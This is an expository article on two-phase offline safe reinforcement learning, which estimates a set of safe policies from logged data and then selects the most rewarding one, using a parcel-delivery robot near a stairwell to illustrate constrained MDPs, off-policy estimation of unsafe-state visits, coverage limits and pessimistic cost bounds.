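# Two-phase offline safe reinforcement learning: estimating a set of safe policies from data, then choosing the best policy in it

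## Unsafe states, logged data and the set of safe policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent should collect as much reward as it can while seldom or never ending up in an unsafe state, such as a collision or a fall. Two-phase offline methods first use recorded data, a simulator or a learned model to estimate which ways of behaving are safe enough, then look for the most rewarding one among them.

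Suppose a robot delivers parcels in an office building, from the post room to the offices at the far end of the floor. The shortest route passes the open top of a stairwell, and a longer one goes round a courtyard. The building's managers have marked a strip of floor at the top of the stairs where they never want the robot to be, because a nudge there could send it down the stairs.

At each time step the robot is in some state (its position, heading and speed) and takes an action (drive on, turn, brake). A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. After every step the robot receives a reward, a number that is higher the sooner the parcel arrives. One delivery is an episode, here 20 steps long. Positions inside the marked strip are unsafe states, which somebody has labelled in advance as states the agent should not enter. The robot has worked for some months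 under a cautious hand-written controller, with a human driver taking over now and then. A log holds every state, action and outcome from that time. The mixture of controller and driver is the behaviour policy, the policy that produced the data.

### The constrained Markov decision process

Researchers usually write the problem down as a constrained Markov decision process, whose standard treatment is Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, the reward $r(s,a)$, a distribution $\mu$ over starting states, and the transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$, which give the chance of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that this chance depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. The constrained version adds a cost $c(s,a)$ and a cost limit $d$, and asks for the policy $\pi$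 that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

If each step in the strip has a cost of 1 and every other step has a cost of 0, the left side of the constraint is the expected number of unsafe steps per delivery. The policies that satisfy the constraint form the safe policy set. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven common ways of writing the constraint and finds that most offline work uses the expected total cost, as above. A different constraint gives a different safe policy set and so a different best policy.

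### Three measures of unsafe behaviour

Write $U$ for the set of unsafe states. The visit rate is the average share of time steps that a policy spends there:

$$v(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\{s_t\in U\}\Big].$$

The episode violation probability is the chance of entering at least once:

$$p(\pi)=\Pr\nolimits_\pi\big(s_t\in U\ \text{for some}\ t\le T\big).$$

Per-step risk belongs to a single action in a single safe state. It is the chance that the very next state is unsafe:

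$$k(s,a)=\sum_{s'\in U}P(s'\mid s,a).$$

A policy respects a cap on per-step risk if the risk of every action it might take from a safe state stays under the cap. In *A Two-Phase Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Finding the Safe Policy Space*, Westley and Rens build their method on per-step risk.

One policy for the robot, A, enters the strip in 1% of deliveries but gets stuck there for 10 of the 20 steps, so its visit rate is 1% × 10/20 = 0.5%. Another policy, B, crosses a corner of the strip in 5% of deliveries and leaves after one step, so its visit rate is 5% × 1/20 = 0.25%. A visit-rate cap of 0.3% therefore admits only B, while an episode cap of 2% admits only A.

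A third policy, C, drives a little close to the edge all the way, with a 0.2% chance at every step of slipping into the strip for a single step. Over 20 steps, the chance of at least one entry is $1-0.998^{20}$, or about 3.9%. Over a 200-step delivery, it would be about 33%. Suppose that A and B, by contrast, each risk entering the strip only at one turn by the stairs.

| Policy | Visit rate | Episode violation probability | Largest per-step risk |
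|---|---|---|---|
| A: enters rarely, gets stuck | 0.5% | 1% | 1% |
| B: clips the corner | 0.25% | 5% | 5% |
| C: always slightly too close | about 0.2% | about 3.9% | 0.2% |
| Cap | 0.3% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Policies within the cap | B and C | A | C |

The first two measures do constrain each other. An episode with any unsafe steps at all has between 1 and $T$ of them, and taking averages gives

$$v(\pi)\le p(\pi)\le T\,v(\pi).$$

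Policy B sits exactly at the upper end (20 × 0.25% = 5%), because each of its violations lasts one step. A designer can therefore get an episode guarantee from a visit-rate cap by making the cap $T$ times smaller. Here, a visit rate of at most 0.1% ensures that at most 2% of deliveries have a violation. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) point out in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that the converse fails, since a policy can meet the episode cap without meeting the smaller visit-rate cap. Policy A meets the 2% episode cap, but its visit rate is five times the 0.1% cap, so using the visit-rate cap rules out an acceptable policy.

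Chen and colleagues also show that, if the episode cap is $\delta$, the best policy under the tightened visit-rate cap earns at most $\lambda\delta(T-1)/T$ less reward than the best policy under the episode cap. Here $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier of the tightened constraint, roughly the extra reward gained per unit of loosening. The loss is small when safety is easy to achieve but can be large when it is hard. The result assumes that the policy class can represent any behaviour.

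The right measure depends on the harm. If the robot blocks people on the stairs when it is in the strip, the time it spends there matters, and B is better than A. If a single entry may end in a fall, the episode probability is the natural measure, because a 5% cap on the visit rate would let a robot with 20-step deliveries spend one step in the strip on every trip. Chen and colleagues make this objection to cumulative limits in general, using the example of driving, where one collision is already too many. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, likewise want an explicit bound on the probability that an episode goes wrong. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that robotics specifications often take this form, for instance as a limit on the probability of hitting an obstacle during an episode.

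The conflict disappears if entering an unsafe state ends the episode, as a real tumble down the stairs would. The number of unsafe steps is then either 0 or 1, so its expected value equals the probability of a violation. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) prove this in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, which allows the ordinary constrained model to limit the probability of a violation during an episode. The equality holds only when the costs are undiscounted. Many algorithms instead multiply the weight of each successive step by a constant factor. With a factor of 0.9, an accident at step 20 would count for only about 14% as much as one at step 1.

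### Occupancy and the linear programme

Suppose for now that the designer knows the transition probabilities. Finding the best safe policy still looks difficult, because the visit rate is not a simple function of the policy. For example, say the robot enters the strip only if it turns towards the stairs at one junction, with probability $x$, and then cuts the next corner, with probability $y$. Its chance of entering is $xy$, so doubling both probabilities quadruples that chance.

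The way round this is to change the unknowns. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, give a compact account of the standard method. In place of the policy, one solves for its occupancy, a table with one entry for every time step, state and action:

$$q_t(s,a)=\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t=s,\ a_t=a).$$

Averaged over time steps, the entries give the share of its time that the robot spends taking each action in each place. The visit rate is then

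$$v(\pi)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{s\in U}\sum_a q_t(s,a).$$

The visit rate is a weighted sum of the occupancy's entries, with weight $1/T$ on entries for the strip and zero on all others, so it is linear in the occupancy. The product $xy$ no longer makes it nonlinear, because $xy$ is now the value of a single entry, "cuts the corner by the stairs". Expected reward is also a weighted sum of the entries, so it is linear too.

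Not every table of numbers is the occupancy of some policy. The robot cannot be in the corridor at step 8 more often than its moves at step 7 brought it there. Conditions of this kind are linear too, and together with the cap $\varepsilon$ on the visit rate they give the whole problem:

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{q\ge 0}\ & \sum_{t,s,a} q_t(s,a)\,r(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\ & \frac1T\sum_{t}\sum_{s\in U}\sum_a q_t(s,a)\le\varepsilon,\\
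& \sum_a q_t(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,q_{t-1}(s',a')\quad\text{for } t\ge 2 \text{ and every } s,\\
& \sum_a q_1(s,a)=\mu(s)\quad\text{for every } s.
\end{aligned}$$

This is a linear programme, a type of problem for which fast and exact solvers have existed for decades. The solution $q$ defines a policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$ with probability $q_t(s,a)/\sum_b q_t(s,b)$. If the denominator is zero, the policy never reaches $s$ at step $t$, so the action there can be chosen arbitrarily.

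The best policy may have to choose actions at random. Suppose the stairwell route earns 10 per delivery at a visit rate of 0.5%, and the courtyard route earns 6 at 0.1%. Under a cap of 0.3%, a robot that must always take the same route has to use the courtyard. A robot that picks either route with equal probability earns 8 on average, and its average visit rate is 0.3%, exactly the cap. A building manager might still reasonably object, since half of the deliveries carry the full risk of the stairwell.

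The coin toss arises because a visit-rate cap is one budget for the whole building, so risk that the robot takes at one corner leaves less for the others. The usual shortcut for Markov decision processes, which works backwards from the end and picks the best action in each state separately, therefore does not work. A policy that is best for one distribution of starting states also need not be best for another, as Tercan and Ozay (2025) stress in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. If a second post room opens next to the stairs, for example, the old policy may even exceed the cap.

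The other two measures fit the same framework with small changes. A per-step cap sets the entries of forbidden actions to zero. It needs no shared budget, so the designer can decide about each action separately. Time shares don't determine the episode probability, because entering the strip in 1% of episodes for ten steps gives the same visit rate as entering it in 10% for one step. Adding a flag to the state that records whether the robot has already been in the strip solves this. The probability that the flag is set at the end is again a linear quantity, but the number of states doubles.

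A floor plan with 1,000 cells, 5 actions and 20 steps gives 100,000 unknowns, which a modern solver can handle. A robot whose state is a camera image has too many states for such a table. In practice, the designer also usually has the log but doesn't know $P$.

*Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) applies the occupancy formulation to logged data, where the difficulty is partial coverage. Coverage is the degree to which the log contains the states and actions that a new policy would reach. If the cautious controller never went near the stairwell, the log has no data on how the wheels behave on the smooth floor there, and no calculation can replace that data. Off-policy evaluation, which estimates a new policy's visit rate from old data, has the same limitation. The policies judged safe from these estimates form the estimated safe set. This set can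 differ from the true one by including unsafe policies, which endangers the robot, and by excluding safe ones, which only reduces reward.

### Two phases, and why anyone separates them

The estimation phase produces an estimate $\hat\Pi$ of the set of safe policies without using the final task reward. The selection phase then searches $\hat\Pi$ for the policy with the highest expected reward. Westley and Rens describe the same scheme, in which one finds the "safe policy space" and then runs ordinary reinforcement learning inside it with any algorithm.

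If the first phase could describe the set of safe policies exactly, splitting the problem in two would lead to the same best policy as searching and checking safety together. But the set is vast. Even the small floor plan above allows $5^{1000}$ ways to fix one action per cell, not counting randomized policies. Every two-phase method therefore uses a simpler description of the set, and a conservative description leaves out good policies.

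*SPoRt*, the method of Cloete and colleagues, runs an existing base policy for many episodes in its first phase and counts violations. If 300 deliveries pass without one, the designer can be about 95% confident that the violation probability is at most 1%, since a policy with a higher probability would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The second phase then chooses from the set of all policies that never make any action more than $\alpha$ times as likely as the base policy does. Over $T$ steps, the bound on the violation probability grows by a factor of $\alpha^T$. With 20 steps and $\alpha=1.05$, the 1% becomes about 2.7%, and with $\alpha=1.1$ it becomes 6.7%. With 200 steps, even $\alpha=1.05$ gives a bound far above 100%. The guarantee is valid and needs no model of the building, but it is useful only for short episodes or for policies that hardly differ from the base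 policy.

One reason to split the problem into two phases is that what is learned about safety can be reused. The head of the stairs is dangerous whether the robot carries parcels or collects cups, so a designer who has worked out how to avoid it should not have to start again for each job. This is the main argument of *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020). They trained a predictor of future failure on one task, then used it to restrict what the agent could do while it learned another. In simulated navigation, four-legged walking and manipulation with a robot hand, these agents learned the new task faster and with substantially fewer failures than agents trained with standard methods. This knowledge carries over only to the extent that the physics stays the same, and a robot takes longer to stop with a heavy load than when empty.

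Sometimes an agent also has to learn about safety first because the reward is not yet known. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) consider an agent that trains in a laboratory before its real task is settled. It can observe what is unsafe there and is allowed to make mistakes, so it learns to explore safely without a reward. Once the task is known, safety violations are no longer acceptable, and the first agent guides a second until the second is reliable.

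The remaining reason is that two-phase methods try to confine failures to places where they do little harm. Some failures are needed, because an agent cannot learn what a fall is like from data without falls. Westley and Rens observe that a self-driving car that learns only from penalties for crashing has to crash first. Srinivasan and colleagues list some less harmful sources of failure data: a simulator, a slow-moving robot, a session with a human at hand, or records of past accidents. Single-optimisation methods, which pursue reward and safety together, usually through a penalty, can also learn from these sources, but they do not produce a separate description of safety that can be used for the next task.

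The risks of the selection phase vary considerably between methods. Some methods use only the data already collected. *LexiSafe* (2026) first trains a policy for low safety cost on a fixed dataset, then fine-tunes the same network for reward on that dataset. The robot never moves during training, so training can't cause an accident, but no new data can correct a mistaken estimate until deployment.

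Other methods let the agent learn in the real environment, within the limits from the first phase. *Learning to be Safe* and *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both work this way. The first phase of the 2026 paper's method trains a policy to return the system to safety, then freezes it. In the second phase, a task policy proposes an action at each step, and a small optimisation moves that action into the set of actions after which the frozen policy can still do so. New experience can correct errors about reward and possibly about safety, but it reveals a safety error only when the system actually enters the strip.

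A more modest option is to prepare a few finished policies in advance, try each on a limited number of real deliveries, and keep the best. The robot then carries out only a few known behaviours instead of everything a learning agent might try, but the final policy can be no better than the best one prepared.

In the strict sense, "offline" means learning from a fixed log with no further interaction. Wachi and colleagues stretch the term slightly when they call safe offline learning promising where there is enough data "or high-fidelity simulation". Westley and Rens run their first phase "in silico", in a simulator where the agent explores freely and breaks the rules as often as it needs to. A designer with a simulator can try any action in any state, including a full-speed run at the stairs, so coverage is hardly a problem, but the simulated floor may be less slippery than the real one. A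 log comes from the real floor but covers only the parts of it where the behaviour policy drove.

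## Estimating unsafe-state visits from logged data

The most direct way to measure how often a policy enters an unsafe state is to run it and count the visits. In logged data, we can count these visits directly only for the behaviour policy, so we need off-policy evaluation to estimate them for any other policy.

### Counting failures

If a fixed policy makes $N$ deliveries and enters the strip in $m$ of them, the estimate of its episode violation probability is $m/N$. The same deliveries also give an estimate of the visit rate. Both estimates are unbiased and require only the episodes and the labels. They are not very informative when $m$ is zero. After 1,000 clean deliveries the estimate is 0%, but a policy that fails on average once in 2,000 deliveries would still complete 1,000 without a failure about 61% of the time.

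The failure-free bound, the general rule behind the earlier figure of 300 clean deliveries for 1%, gives a more useful number than zero. Let $p$ be the true violation probability, and suppose that the deliveries are independent. The chance that all $N$ are clean is $(1-p)^N$, which shrinks as $p$ grows. Any policy with $p>\varepsilon$ therefore produces a clean run with probability less than

$$\beta=(1-\varepsilon)^N .$$

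So $N$ clean deliveries support "at most $\varepsilon$" with confidence $1-\beta$, which is the form in which Cloete and colleagues state the result. Solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon=1-\beta^{1/N}\approx\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{N}.$$

At 95% confidence, the bound is roughly $3/N$, because $\ln 20$ is about 3. After 1,000 clean deliveries, the upper bound on the violation probability is about 0.3%. To certify a bound of 1 in 10,000, the designer needs $\ln 0.05/\ln 0.9999$, or about 30,000, clean deliveries. At 50 deliveries a day, that takes 600 days.

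The test is also hard on good policies. One that fails in 0.1% of deliveries is three times safer than the 0.3% it has to demonstrate, but it gets through 1,000 deliveries without a failure only 37% of the time. A single failure need not end the matter, because Cloete and colleagues also give the version for $k$ failures:

$$\beta=\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

With one failure in 1,000 deliveries, the 95% bound rises from 0.3% to about 0.47%.

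In the formula, $N$ has to count episodes rather than steps, because steps within one delivery depend on each other. Policy A, for example, stays in the strip for 10 steps once it enters. Treating the 20,000 steps in 1,000 deliveries as separate trials would give an unjustified bound of 0.015%. The bound also applies only to a single policy that is chosen beforehand and left unchanged. A designer who tests many policies and reports the one with the fewest unsafe visits has to correct for having selected it from the results.

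### Importance sampling

Importance sampling takes episodes from the behaviour policy $\pi_b$ and gives more weight to those that the new policy $\pi$ would have produced more often. Under $\pi$, the probability of a particular delivery is the chance of its starting state times, for every step, the probability of the action and the probability of the transition that followed. Under $\pi_b$ it is the same product with different action probabilities. When one divides the first by the second, the unknown transition probabilities cancel, and only the actions remain:

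$$w_i=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_{it}\mid s_{it})}{\pi_b(a_{it}\mid s_{it})},\qquad
\hat p(\pi)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N w_i\,\mathbb 1\{\text{episode } i \text{ enters } U\}.$$

The estimate is right on average if $\pi_b$ gives some probability to every action that $\pi$ might take. It requires complete episodes and the action probabilities of both policies. For the office robot, nobody knows how likely the human driver was to brake. Researchers usually estimate the logged policy's probabilities from the log. *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), for instance, counts how often each action occurs and adds half a count to every action, so that none has probability zero.

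Importance sampling becomes unreliable over long episodes because it multiplies the probability ratios from every step. Suppose the behaviour policy keeps left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2 at every step, while the new policy always keeps left. Each step on the left has a ratio of $1/0.8=1.25$. A delivery that keeps left for all 20 steps therefore has a weight of $1.25^{20}$, or about 87, while every other delivery has a weight of zero.

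Only $0.8^{20}$, about 1.2%, of the logged deliveries match the new policy throughout, so a log of 1,000 deliveries has about 12 usable ones. If the new policy's true violation probability is 1%, then about 89% of the time none of those 12 contains a violation, and the estimate is exactly zero. If one of them does, the estimate is 8.7%. The estimate still averages 1% over many logs, but the designer has only one log. With 200 steps, the weight would be about $2\times10^{19}$, and no log of realistic size would contain a matching delivery.

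*Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) tests importance sampling in MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robots. Consistent with the arithmetic, the estimates vanished or had explosive variance, even though 90% of the actions in the data came from the policy under evaluation and the other 10% were random.

Several refinements soften the problem. Whether the robot is in the strip at step 8 depends only on its first seven actions, so per-decision importance sampling leaves the later ratios out. A weighted version also divides by the sum of the weights. Applied to the visit rate, the two together give

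$$\hat v(\pi)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\sum_i w_{i,t-1}\,\mathbb 1\{s_{it}\in U\}}{\sum_i w_{i,t-1}},$$

where $w_{i,t-1}$ is the product of the ratios before step $t$. This estimate can't exceed 100%, but it has some bias, and it still rests on a handful of episodes if only a handful have any weight. Doubly robust estimators start from a learned prediction of the cost and use importance sampling only to correct the prediction's errors. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* includes one in its comparison, and it ran into the same trouble.

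Importance sampling works much better when the designer can choose the sampling policy. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's weights so that a rare event happens more often, then correct for the change. For events with probabilities below $10^{-7}$, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain counting for the same computing effort. However, the method requires running the altered model, which is acceptable in a simulator but too dangerous in a real environment where the rare event could cause harm.

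### Fitted Q-evaluation

Another approach avoids products by learning a function that predicts future cost. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) proposed fitted Q-evaluation in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* to check whether a policy learned from a log meets its constraints. Their version handles any discounted cost. It can estimate the violation probability if the cost is set to 1 on the first entry into the strip and 0 at every other step, with no discounting.

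Let $Q_k(s,a)$ be the chance that the robot enters the strip within $k$ steps if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. Set $Q_0=0$. In round $k$, each logged transition $(s_i,a_i,s_i')$ from a safe state receives the target

$$y_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s_i'\in U,\\[2pt] \sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s_i')\,Q_{k-1}(s_i',a') & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and an ordinary regression fits $Q_k$ to these targets:

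$$Q_k=\arg\min_{f}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(s_i,a_i)-y_i\big)^2 .$$

The first round yields the per-step risk. If 2 of 100 logged corner cuts ended in the strip, $Q_1$ for cutting the corner is 0.02. In the second round, the regression assigns 0.01 to the turn that leads to that corner if the new policy cuts the corner half the time and otherwise stays clear. After $T-1$ rounds, averaging over the starting positions and the policy's first actions gives $\hat p(\pi)$.

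The method needs only single transitions, not the behaviour policy's action probabilities. It can also combine parts of different deliveries, such as a turn from one driver's shift and a corner from another's. But the targets depend on $Q_{k-1}$ at actions that $\pi$ would take, and the log may not contain those actions. If no driver ever cut the corner, the regression still produces an estimate for doing so by extrapolating from wide turns and slow passes, and that estimate is used in the next round's targets as if it were data.

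Le and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In an 8×8 grid of ice with holes, it did about as well as the best doubly robust estimators. In a racing game whose state is a 96×96 colour image, they used about 1,500 logged drives to estimate how much a policy would brake and how far it would stray from the lane centre. The method was clearly more accurate there than importance sampling and two doubly robust methods.

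Later results are less encouraging for cost estimates. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method that switches between trained policies according to the cost limit, and includes a variant that uses fitted Q-evaluation for both reward and cost. The estimated costs exceeded the limit so often that the agent kept falling back on the lowest-cost action and earned little reward. Fitted reward estimates did not cause this problem. The paper hypothesizes that cost estimates have to be accurate in absolute terms because the agent compares them with a fixed limit, while reward estimates only have to rank actions correctly.

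Underestimating risk is more dangerous than overestimating it, and it happens as soon as an algorithm optimises against its own estimates. If ten actions each carry a true risk of 2%, and their estimates have independent errors of about one percentage point, the lowest estimate will average around 0.5%, and an algorithm that looks for low cost will pick that action. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested two established training methods for this bias by comparing their learned cost estimates with the average cost over 1,000 real episodes of the current policy. It found consistent and significant underestimates in several environments. The agents were learning online, so the size of the bias may differ for a fixed log. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*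 (Li and Kooij, 2026) also attributes some of the constraint violations in methods that learn from stored experience to biased cost estimates. The bias enters when the selection phase reuses the estimates it is trying to lower, and not when evaluating one fixed policy, because that doesn't involve picking the lowest of several estimates.

### Correcting where the policy spends its time

The trouble with importance sampling came from asking how likely a whole delivery was. To estimate a visit rate, it is enough to know how much more time the new policy would spend in each place than the log does. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, applied importance sampling to these shares of time directly. Write $d_\pi(s,a)$ for the new policy's occupancy averaged over time steps, and $d_D(s,a)$ for the same quantity in the log. Then

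$$w(s,a)=\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{d_D(s,a)},\qquad \hat v(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(s_i,a_i)\,\mathbb 1\{s_i\in U\}.$$

If 0.1% of the logged steps are in the strip and the new policy would be there three times as often, the estimate is 0.3%. Each step has a single ratio, regardless of episode length.

The difficulty is that nobody has observed $d_\pi$. Methods in this family, known as DICE (distribution correction estimation), find the weights from the same bookkeeping as in the linear programme. The reweighted time in each state must equal the reweighted flow into it:

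$$\sum_a w(s,a)\,d_D(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,w(s',a')\,d_D(s',a').$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor just under 1, $d_\pi$ is the share of time discounted by $\gamma$, and the logged transitions replace $P$. After reweighting, the actions in each state must also follow $\pi$. The inputs are single transitions and a sample of starting states.

If the weights break the flow condition, the estimate can look plausible but be badly wrong. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found this problem in several recent methods. These methods simplify the gradient to make training more stable, but the resulting weights are only ratios of action probabilities, $\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_b(a\mid s)$. Suppose the logging policy takes the stairwell corridor in 1 of 100 deliveries, the new policy always takes it, and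 the two drive identically inside it. The action ratio inside the corridor is 1, but the correct weight is 100, so the simplified method would estimate the time in the strip at a hundredth of its true value.

Kim and colleagues added a step that recovers proper weights, and measured the root mean square error in the estimated discounted reward on three simulated walking and running robots. Estimating cost instead of reward would use the same weights.

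| Estimator | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action ratios only | 90.6 | 87.6 | 111.6 |
| With recovered weights | 20.7 | 26.4 | 9.2 |
| DualDICE (2019) | 58.1 | 162.8 | 20.5 |
| Liu and colleagues' 2018 method | 78.6 | 57.9 | 90.0 |

The recovered weights perform best on all three robots, while DualDICE is second best on two of them and worst on HalfCheetah. A designer could hardly have predicted these results from the log.

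Results on DSRL, a public collection of datasets and tasks for offline safe reinforcement learning, give indirect evidence about the accuracy of cost estimates. An older method, COptiDICE, raises the penalty on cost until its estimated cost meets the limit, so with accurate estimates its policies' costs should be at or below that limit. In Kim and colleagues' tests, their costs averaged 1.78, 1.47 and 1.58 times the limit in the three groups of tasks, and reached 5.39 times the limit on one task. The new method, with recovered weights, averaged 0.71, 0.77 and 0.85 times the limit. Some of COptiDICE's overshoot may come from turning weights into a policy, which adds errors of its own.

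The kind of error matters as well as its size, because bias is harder to notice than variance. A designer can detect variance by resampling the log and repeating the calculation, but repeated calculations that share a bias agree with each other. *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) reports both kinds of error on two simulated sepsis-treatment tasks. Variance caused most of the error in ordinary importance sampling on both tasks. Bias caused most of the error in two DICE methods on both tasks, and in fitted Q-evaluation on the one task for which the paper divides that method's error into bias and variance.

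### Coverage and what no estimator can recover

All of these methods depend on coverage. Its usual measure is the concentrability coefficient, the largest factor by which the new policy's share of time exceeds the log's:

$$C_\pi=\max_{s,a}\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{d_D(s,a)}.$$

If the new policy would spend 2% of its time on the landing by the stairs and 0.01% of the logged steps are there, the coefficient is at least 200. A log of 20,000 steps would contain about two steps on the landing, and the safety estimate would depend on them. If the log contains none, the coefficient is infinite.

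If the coefficient is infinite, no estimator can guarantee an accurate answer from the logs alone. Suppose two buildings differ only in the landing, which has a rough floor in the first and a polished floor in the second. A policy that crosses the landing never slips in the first building but slips into the strip half the time in the second. The cautious controller never goes there, so any given log is equally likely in both buildings. Any estimator has to give the same answer for the same log, so it will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of the buildings. Telling them apart requires outside knowledge, such as a physical model of the wheels.

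When the coefficient is finite, it still inflates the error. Le and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error of fitted Q-evaluation is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{1/2}}{(1-\gamma)^{3/2}}\Big(\sqrt{\kappa}\,(2b+\eta)+\text{a term that shrinks with every round}\Big).$$

In this bound, $b$ measures how poorly the chosen class of functions can represent one round of the calculation, and $\eta$ is the sampling error, which roughly halves when the data quadruple. The coefficient $\kappa$ resembles $C_\pi$ but covers every possible sequence of policies, and it is never below 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, the factor in front is close to 1,000, so a sampling error of 0.001 could become an error of one unsafe step. Actual errors are usually far smaller than this worst case, but the theorem is of little use as a certificate for long tasks.

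The coefficient can be very large even in a small environment. Le and colleagues mention the "combination lock", in which only one exact sequence of actions leads to the far end. With two actions and 20 steps, a random behaviour policy reaches it about once in a million episodes. More recent theory relaxes the conditions on the functions but still requires coverage. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) shows that complete trajectories are enough for efficient evaluation if value functions are linear in known features and concentrability holds.

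Theorists distinguish full coverage, in which the log covers whatever any policy might do, from partial coverage, in which it covers only the best safe policy. In *Safe and Efficient*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) argue that full coverage makes no sense for safety, since the behaviour policy would have had to visit every dangerous state and try every dangerous action. Their algorithm needs only partial coverage. That weaker requirement is less helpful for a two-phase method, because the estimation phase runs before the task reward is known. The best policy can't be identified at that stage, so the method has to evaluate many policies that the log covers poorly.

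### Pessimistic cost estimates

A common response is to assume the worst about anything uncertain, which in practice means replacing the cost estimate with an upper bound. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) trains several cost functions on the same data and uses

$$Q_{\text{upper}}(s,a)=\bar Q(s,a)+k\cdot\mathrm{Std}\big(Q^{1}(s,a),\dots,Q^{E}(s,a)\big),$$

where $\bar Q$ is their mean and $k$ sets the degree of caution. Suppose five such functions put the visit rate of policy B at 0.15%, 0.20%, 0.25%, 0.30% and 0.35%. The mean is 0.25%, which happens to be the truth, and the standard deviation is about 0.07 points. Under a cap of 0.3%, the mean would admit the policy, but with $k=1$ the upper estimate is 0.32% and the policy is out. The paper accepts that the safeguard narrows the set of feasible policies. It also works only as well as disagreement between the functions tracks their error,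 and functions that share the same data and design can all be wrong together about the polished landing.

*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) trains the cost function so that unsafe actions, and actions outside the data, have an average cost of at least a chosen threshold. It does this without relying on disagreement, so it covers the case of a corner that nobody cut in the data. However, it also treats a safe shortcut as dangerous if the shortcut is new, so it tends to keep the robot close to what the controller and the driver already did.

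Statistical confidence bounds are a less arbitrary form of pessimism because their width depends on the amount of data. Interval models do something similar for small tabular problems, using transition counts. *Constrained Offline Policy Optimization* (Polosky, da Silva and colleagues, 2022) derives a confidence bound from distribution-correction weights. The bound applies to the sum of a policy's cost and its distance from a reward-maximising reference policy, rather than to the cost alone. The proof requires the weights to be bounded, which is again a coverage condition.

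In a test on a 5×5 grid, using 1,000 random trajectories of 250 steps, both the new method and that of Le and colleagues stayed within all five cost limits. The costs of the new method's policies varied about half as much on average, and its average reward per step was higher, 0.897 against 0.821. So a more cautious method does not always get less reward, at least in a small environment that random behaviour covers thoroughly.

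### Collecting evaluation data safely

If the logged data are too sparse to estimate unsafe-state visits accurately, the designer can collect more using a policy chosen to improve the estimate. The data-collection policy that gives the most accurate estimate may be dangerous to run, so two recent methods add a safety constraint when choosing it.

*SaVeR* (Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak, 2024) measures safety against a trusted default policy. The total safety score over all episodes so far must stay above a fixed fraction of what the default would have achieved. The algorithm keeps a running budget, explores while the budget is positive, and otherwise returns to the default. The paper proves that in some environments no safe procedure can collect the data efficiently, even one that already knows how noisy the rewards are. The method also assumes the transition probabilities are known, which for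 the office robot would mean already knowing most of what we want to estimate about the stairs.

Chen, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, compute the data-collecting policy from an existing log, without a model of the transitions. Among policies whose expected cost is no higher than that of the target policy (the one being evaluated), they look for the one that gives the importance-sampling estimate with the lowest variance. On five simulated robots, their method matched the accuracy of running the target policy while incurring 25% to 58% less cost. In grid worlds, its cost per episode was about 0.85 times the target policy's, compared with about 1.6 times for an earlier method that ignored safety. Because the cost limit depends on the target policy, data collection may be nearly as unsafe as the target policy itself.

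Both methods estimate reward and treat safety as a constraint. When the goal is to estimate the violation probability itself, estimation conflicts with safety, because the most informative data come from a policy that enters the strip more often than the policy being evaluated. A designer who won't run such a policy on the real floor must rely largely on counting episodes without a violation, and needs about 30,000 such deliveries to support an upper bound of 1 in 10,000.

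## Choosing the best candidate and testing it on held-out data

Each estimate so far is for a single policy, but the selection phase chooses among many. Picking the one that looks best favours policies whose risk the data happen to understate.

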